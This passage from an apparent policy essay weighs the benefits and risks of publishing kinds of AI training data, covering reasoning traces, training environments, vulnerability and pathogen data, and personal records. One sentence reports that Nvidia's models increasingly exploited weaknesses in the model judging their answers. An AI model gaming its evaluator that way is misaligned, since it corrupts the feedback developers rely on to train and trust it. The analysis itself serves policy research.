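5. Can people replace it with synthetic data? If they can, a restriction lasts only until someone generates a substitute.

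### Ten kinds of data compared

The table applies the questions to a typical dataset of each kind. M (measured) means an experiment or a count supports the judgement, A (argued) means published work gives reasons for it without testing it directly, and G (guessed) means it rests on plausibility alone.

| Kind of data | Raises a specific danger? | Still scarce? | Do frontier developers have it? | Do defenders need it? | Can synthetic data replace it? |
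|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-domain and web text | Slightly, unless filtered (M) | No (M) | Yes (A) | A little (G) | Partly (M) |
| Archives in under-served languages | Hardly (G) | Yes (M) | Partly (G) | A little (G) | Poorly (A) |
| Code | Somewhat, for hacking (A) | No (M) | Yes (A) | Yes (A) | Partly (M) |
| Scientific literature | Somewhat, in biology (M) | Partly (A) | Mostly (G) | Yes (A) | Poorly, for new findings (A) |
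| Reasoning traces and stronger models' outputs | Indirectly, through general ability (A) | Not in mathematics or code (M) | Yes (G) | Somewhat (G) | Already synthetic (M) |
| Human feedback and training environments | Indirectly, or directly if they teach hacking (G) | The best are (A) | Yes (A) | Somewhat (G) | Where a program can check the answer (M) |
| Vulnerability data | Yes (M) | Only for undisclosed flaws (A) | Partly (G) | Urgently (A) | Partly (A) |
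| Viral sequences | Somewhat (M) | Mostly not (M) | Yes (G) | Urgently in an outbreak (A) | Poorly (G) |
| Functional data on pathogens | Probably (A) | Yes (A) | Probably not (G) | Yes, for vaccines (A) | Poorly (A) |
| Personal data | Yes, for surveillance and fraud (A) | Yes (A) | Large platforms do (A) | For health research (A) | Partly (A) |

Only 13 of the 50 judgements rest on measurement. None of the 13 concerns what data frontier developers hold or what data defenders need, partly because the leading companies don't publish their corpora. Nor do any of them concern functional data on pathogens, for which people propose the strictest controls.

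The ten kinds also leave out some narrow military datasets. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes Zhousidun, an image dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find the radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Such a model needs very little compute. Ukraine's army already runs small models on computers about one-fourteenth as powerful as a single Nvidia H200 chip.

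### Archives and languages

Archives in under-served languages help newcomers at very little risk. Langlais and colleagues point out that other recent openly licensed collections are in English only, and that existing multilingual text is often poor. They cite an audit that found many multilingual datasets were less than half usable and 15 sources had no usable text. A clean archive can substantially help a small developer working in such a language. A frontier company probably gains less, since few of its customers use the language.

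Translation is a weak substitute for original text in other languages. It can carry an instruction from English into Japanese, but it can't recover what a town's newspaper printed in 1890. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's report on a large open model, describes translating examples of safe behaviour from English into six languages. Nvidia checked each example by translating it back and discarded 10 to 15 percent in each language.

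The risk seems low, but this is a guess. A model fluent in Polish could help a fraudster write to Polish pensioners, but existing models already write Polish well. Some communities may still object to publication on the basis of the CARE principles.

### Open reasoning datasets

OpenAI's first reasoning model did not show users its reasoning traces, the working it wrote before each answer. According to *Learning to Reason* (2025), outsiders gained access to such traces when DeepSeek released R1 and OpenAI released its gpt-oss models. Other developers then collected problems and had open-weight models solve them. *OpenThoughts* (2025) lists several of the resulting datasets, including OpenMathReasoning and OpenCodeReasoning, whose questions came from competition websites and public forums.

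Nvidia now does this on a very large scale. It fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Ultra on 3.7 million mathematics samples from DeepSeek's models and 3.5 million programming samples from gpt-oss-120b, and published a collection of its fine-tuning data with the model. In September 2026 it released the training data for *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, together with the proofs it submitted to that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

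Stronger models' outputs can also substitute for proprietary data. Creating an open alternative to Westlaw's summaries of court opinions once seemed to require paying lawyers. Nvidia instead had Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, write 5.4 million summaries from the Common Pile's collection of court decisions. When Nvidia added these and its other legal datasets to the last 100 billion tokens of a small model's training, the model's average score on a large set of legal tests rose from 64.6 to 74.7. Nvidia did not compare the summaries with Westlaw's, so a law firm might still prefer the human-written ones.

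*Motif 3* (2026) describes a model that a newcomer, the South Korean company Motif Technologies, trained mostly on such material. About 70 percent of its roughly 12.5 trillion pretraining tokens came from Nvidia's public collections, and Nvidia's datasets also supplied most of the fine-tuning data. The model has 314 billion parameters but uses 13.2 billion for each token, so the formula C = 6ND gives about 10²⁴ FLOP. That much compute would cost roughly $1.4 million at the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, and it is about a sixth of the estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The table compares Motif 3 with Kimi K2.5's successor.

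| Test | Motif 3 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing faults in real software | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Carrying out tasks at a computer's command line | 74.9 | 65.9 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 83.2 | 81.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 83.4 | 91.1 |
| Scientific programming | 40.6 | 53.5 |

Motif Technologies tested its own model and took Moonshot's scores from public leaderboards, so small differences mean little. It also designed a new kind of model and collected most of the remaining data itself. Even so, Motif matched a leading open-weight model on several practical skills with about as much compute as the follower in the earlier example, and most of its text came from public data.

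In *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 150 studies and reports. They conclude that the quality of post-training reasoning data often matters more than the choice of training algorithm. But the gains also depend on how capable the pretrained model is.

### Open training environments

In a typical training environment for software, the model receives a copy of a real project with a known bug. It reads files, edits them and runs commands until it submits a fix. The environment then scores the fix by running tests the model has not seen.

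In 2025 Prime Intellect, a San Francisco startup that rents out chips and training tools, opened a public hub for environments. Its reason, according to The Decoder's *Prime Intellect launches an open platform for reinforcement learning environments*, was that large laboratories were spending millions on private ones and leaving open developers behind. Prime Intellect offered bounties to contributors, and its *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) counted more than 400 environments and tests after two months. The hub now has more than 2,500, according to the company's *Own Your Intelligence*.

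One environment can hold thousands of tasks. In July 2026, Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* brought 23 public collections into a common format. Together they contain about 365,000 tasks, including 198,000 in software and 138,000 that require searching for information. The contributors include Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley, the Allen Institute for AI, and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai.

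Many of these tasks don't work. In a sound software task, the code must fail the tests before the repair and pass them afterwards. Only 6,275 of the 32,079 tasks in one collection, SWE-rebench-V2, passed Prime Intellect's filtering, though the total of 365,000 includes all of them. The filtering removed only 56 of the 4,578 tasks in another collection, R2E-Gym. Some tasks that pass the checks still reject correct repairs, because their hidden tests require a particular error message or function name. A commons of environments therefore needs at least as much maintenance as a commons of text.

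People can also generate environments. SWE-smith, the largest of the 23 collections, adds bugs to working programs and keeps the tests that detect them. *RLVE* (2025) has 400 small environments for problems such as multiplication and finding the shortest path, and *TRON* (2026) has 520 for visual reasoning. Because a program produces and checks each problem, the supply is almost unlimited.

Generating training data is much harder when no program can judge the answers. Nvidia worked with data vendors on research questions that take 50 to 100 searches to answer, and it got office assignments from the company AfterQuery. It partly replaced human feedback by having one model answer messages from public chatbot conversations and another choose the best answer. But as Nvidia's models improved, they increasingly exploited the judging model's weaknesses, so human judgement will probably remain valuable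 for some time.

Publishing an environment can spoil it as a test, because developers may train on it. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) describes a set of 21 tasks whose makers released three and withheld 18. Researchers can request the withheld tasks, and companies can license them.

The industry has shared tools more readily than its best tasks. Nvidia published its NeMo Gym software partly so that people could build environments together, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). Motif Technologies has used the software for training. In Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025), Meta and Hugging Face announced a shared hub for environments. The technical committee for the related standard, OpenEnv, includes Nvidia, Prime Intellect and Mercor, which sells training data made by experts. The committee coordinates how environments connect to training software. It doesn't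 require companies that use public tasks to contribute any, so OpenEnv lacks one of the main features of Ostrom's commons.

### Where the two aims collide most

Open environments can improve a downloaded model at modest cost. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect fine-tuned an open-weight base model from Z.ai on public traces, many from DeepSeek-R1. Prime Intellect then trained the model in environments with about 73,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and research, plus a set of software repairs. The resulting model beat Z.ai's finished version by 8 percent on a programming test. The project, including experiments, used 512 H200 chips over two months, which would cost about $1.5 million at $2 per chip-hour.

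Narrower projects cost far less. Prime Intellect trained the same family of model on one software collection in two days with six computers, or 48 chips, a run that would cost about $4,600. It also worked with Nvidia on 2,500 office tasks. Training on them for about 11 hours with 128 newer chips raised a model's score on a test of business software from 34.0 to 57.7 percent. These are the company's own figures, and it sells the service that produced them.

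Public tasks probably help followers more than leaders. The model usually makes several attempts at each task, and training learns from the difference between good and bad attempts. If it succeeds with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include at least one success and one failure is:

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This chance is over 99 percent for a follower that succeeds half the time, but about 15 percent for a leader that succeeds 98 percent of the time. As Li and colleagues stress, a task is difficult only relative to a particular model, so a collection that is very useful to a follower may be almost useless to a leader. This narrows the gap between them, as advocates of competition want, but it also brings more developers within reach of any capability the leaders have already passed.

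The skills are also general. Finding a flaw in someone else's program takes much the same ability whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it, though how much training for one task improves the other is a guess. A curator can remove virology papers from a text corpus, but a model that learns to plan, search and recover from mistakes can use those skills in an attack. All of these projects also fall far below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

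A commons could still leave out environments that reward models for breaking into computers, and give defenders access to them first. Most newcomers would lose little, since they want models that can write software or handle office work.

### Data that few newcomers need

Functional data on pathogens adds a lot of risk and little pluralism. A startup that wants to compete with OpenAI or a ministry that wants a chatbot in its own language doesn't need measurements of how a virus evades antibodies. The main users are vaccine developers and other specialists, whom a trusted research environment can admit individually. Some of the burden of controls would fall on small biotechnology companies. Bloomfield and colleagues hope that controls would also lead laboratories to standardise their data, making it more useful to researchers with access.

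The case for restricting viral sequences is weaker, since most are already public. A quick registration is probably as much as the risk justifies.

For vulnerability data, the timing of publication matters more than whether access is permanently restricted. An open-weight model can turn a published Firefox fix into a working attack for roughly $1,000, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A short delay before publication would protect people who have not yet updated, while a permanent restriction would mostly hinder researchers.

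People who fear concentrated power also have reason to guard personal data. Gupta and Reddie point out that states in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America already import AI surveillance tools, which can help officials suppress dissent. Publishing more records about citizens would give those officials more data to use with these tools. Health researchers can usually work with records inside trusted research environments, without the records being published.

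### How values change the ranking

A simple score shows how much the ranking depends on what a person fears. Let P be how much a new public release would help newcomers and D how much danger it would add, each from 0 to 3. Someone who fears concentration more than misuse might score the release as 3P − D, and someone who fears misuse more might score it as P − 3D. The values below are guesses based on the answers to the five questions.

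| Kind of data | P | D | Fears concentration more: score and rank | Fears misuse more: score and rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning traces and stronger models' outputs | 3 | 2 | 7, joint 1st | −3, joint 6th |
| Human feedback and training environments | 3 | 2 | 7, joint 1st | −3, joint 6th |
| Archives in under-served languages | 2 | 0 | 6, 3rd | 2, 1st |
| Scientific literature | 2 | 1 | 5, 4th | −1, 3rd |
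| Public-domain and web text | 1 | 0 | 3, 5th | 1, 2nd |
| Code | 1 | 1 | 2, joint 6th | −2, joint 4th |
| Viral sequences | 1 | 1 | 2, joint 6th | −2, joint 4th |
| Personal data | 1 | 2 | 1, 8th | −5, 8th |
| Vulnerability data | 1 | 3 | 0, joint 9th | −8, joint 9th |
| Functional data on pathogens | 1 | 3 | 0, joint 9th | −8, joint 9th |

Reasoning traces and training environments change rank the most, from joint first to joint sixth. Personal data, vulnerability data and functional data on pathogens keep their places at the bottom. Archives stay in the top three, and scientific literature moves by only one place. Two people with opposite fears could therefore agree to pay for digitising archives and to guard functional data on pathogens, but still disagree about Nvidia's next release of reasoning traces.

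That disagreement depends heavily on a guess about how dangerous reasoning traces are. If their danger were rated 1 instead of 2, they would rise to third place for the person who fears misuse more. Researchers could test the danger from environments by training one copy of a model on ordinary software tasks and comparing its hacking ability with that of a copy without that training.

A negative score is also a poor reason to restrict data that is easy to make. Anyone with DeepSeek's weights can generate more mathematics traces, so withholding a new collection would achieve little. Someone worried about misuse would do better to focus on environments that teach hacking and the outputs of closed models that still outperform open ones.
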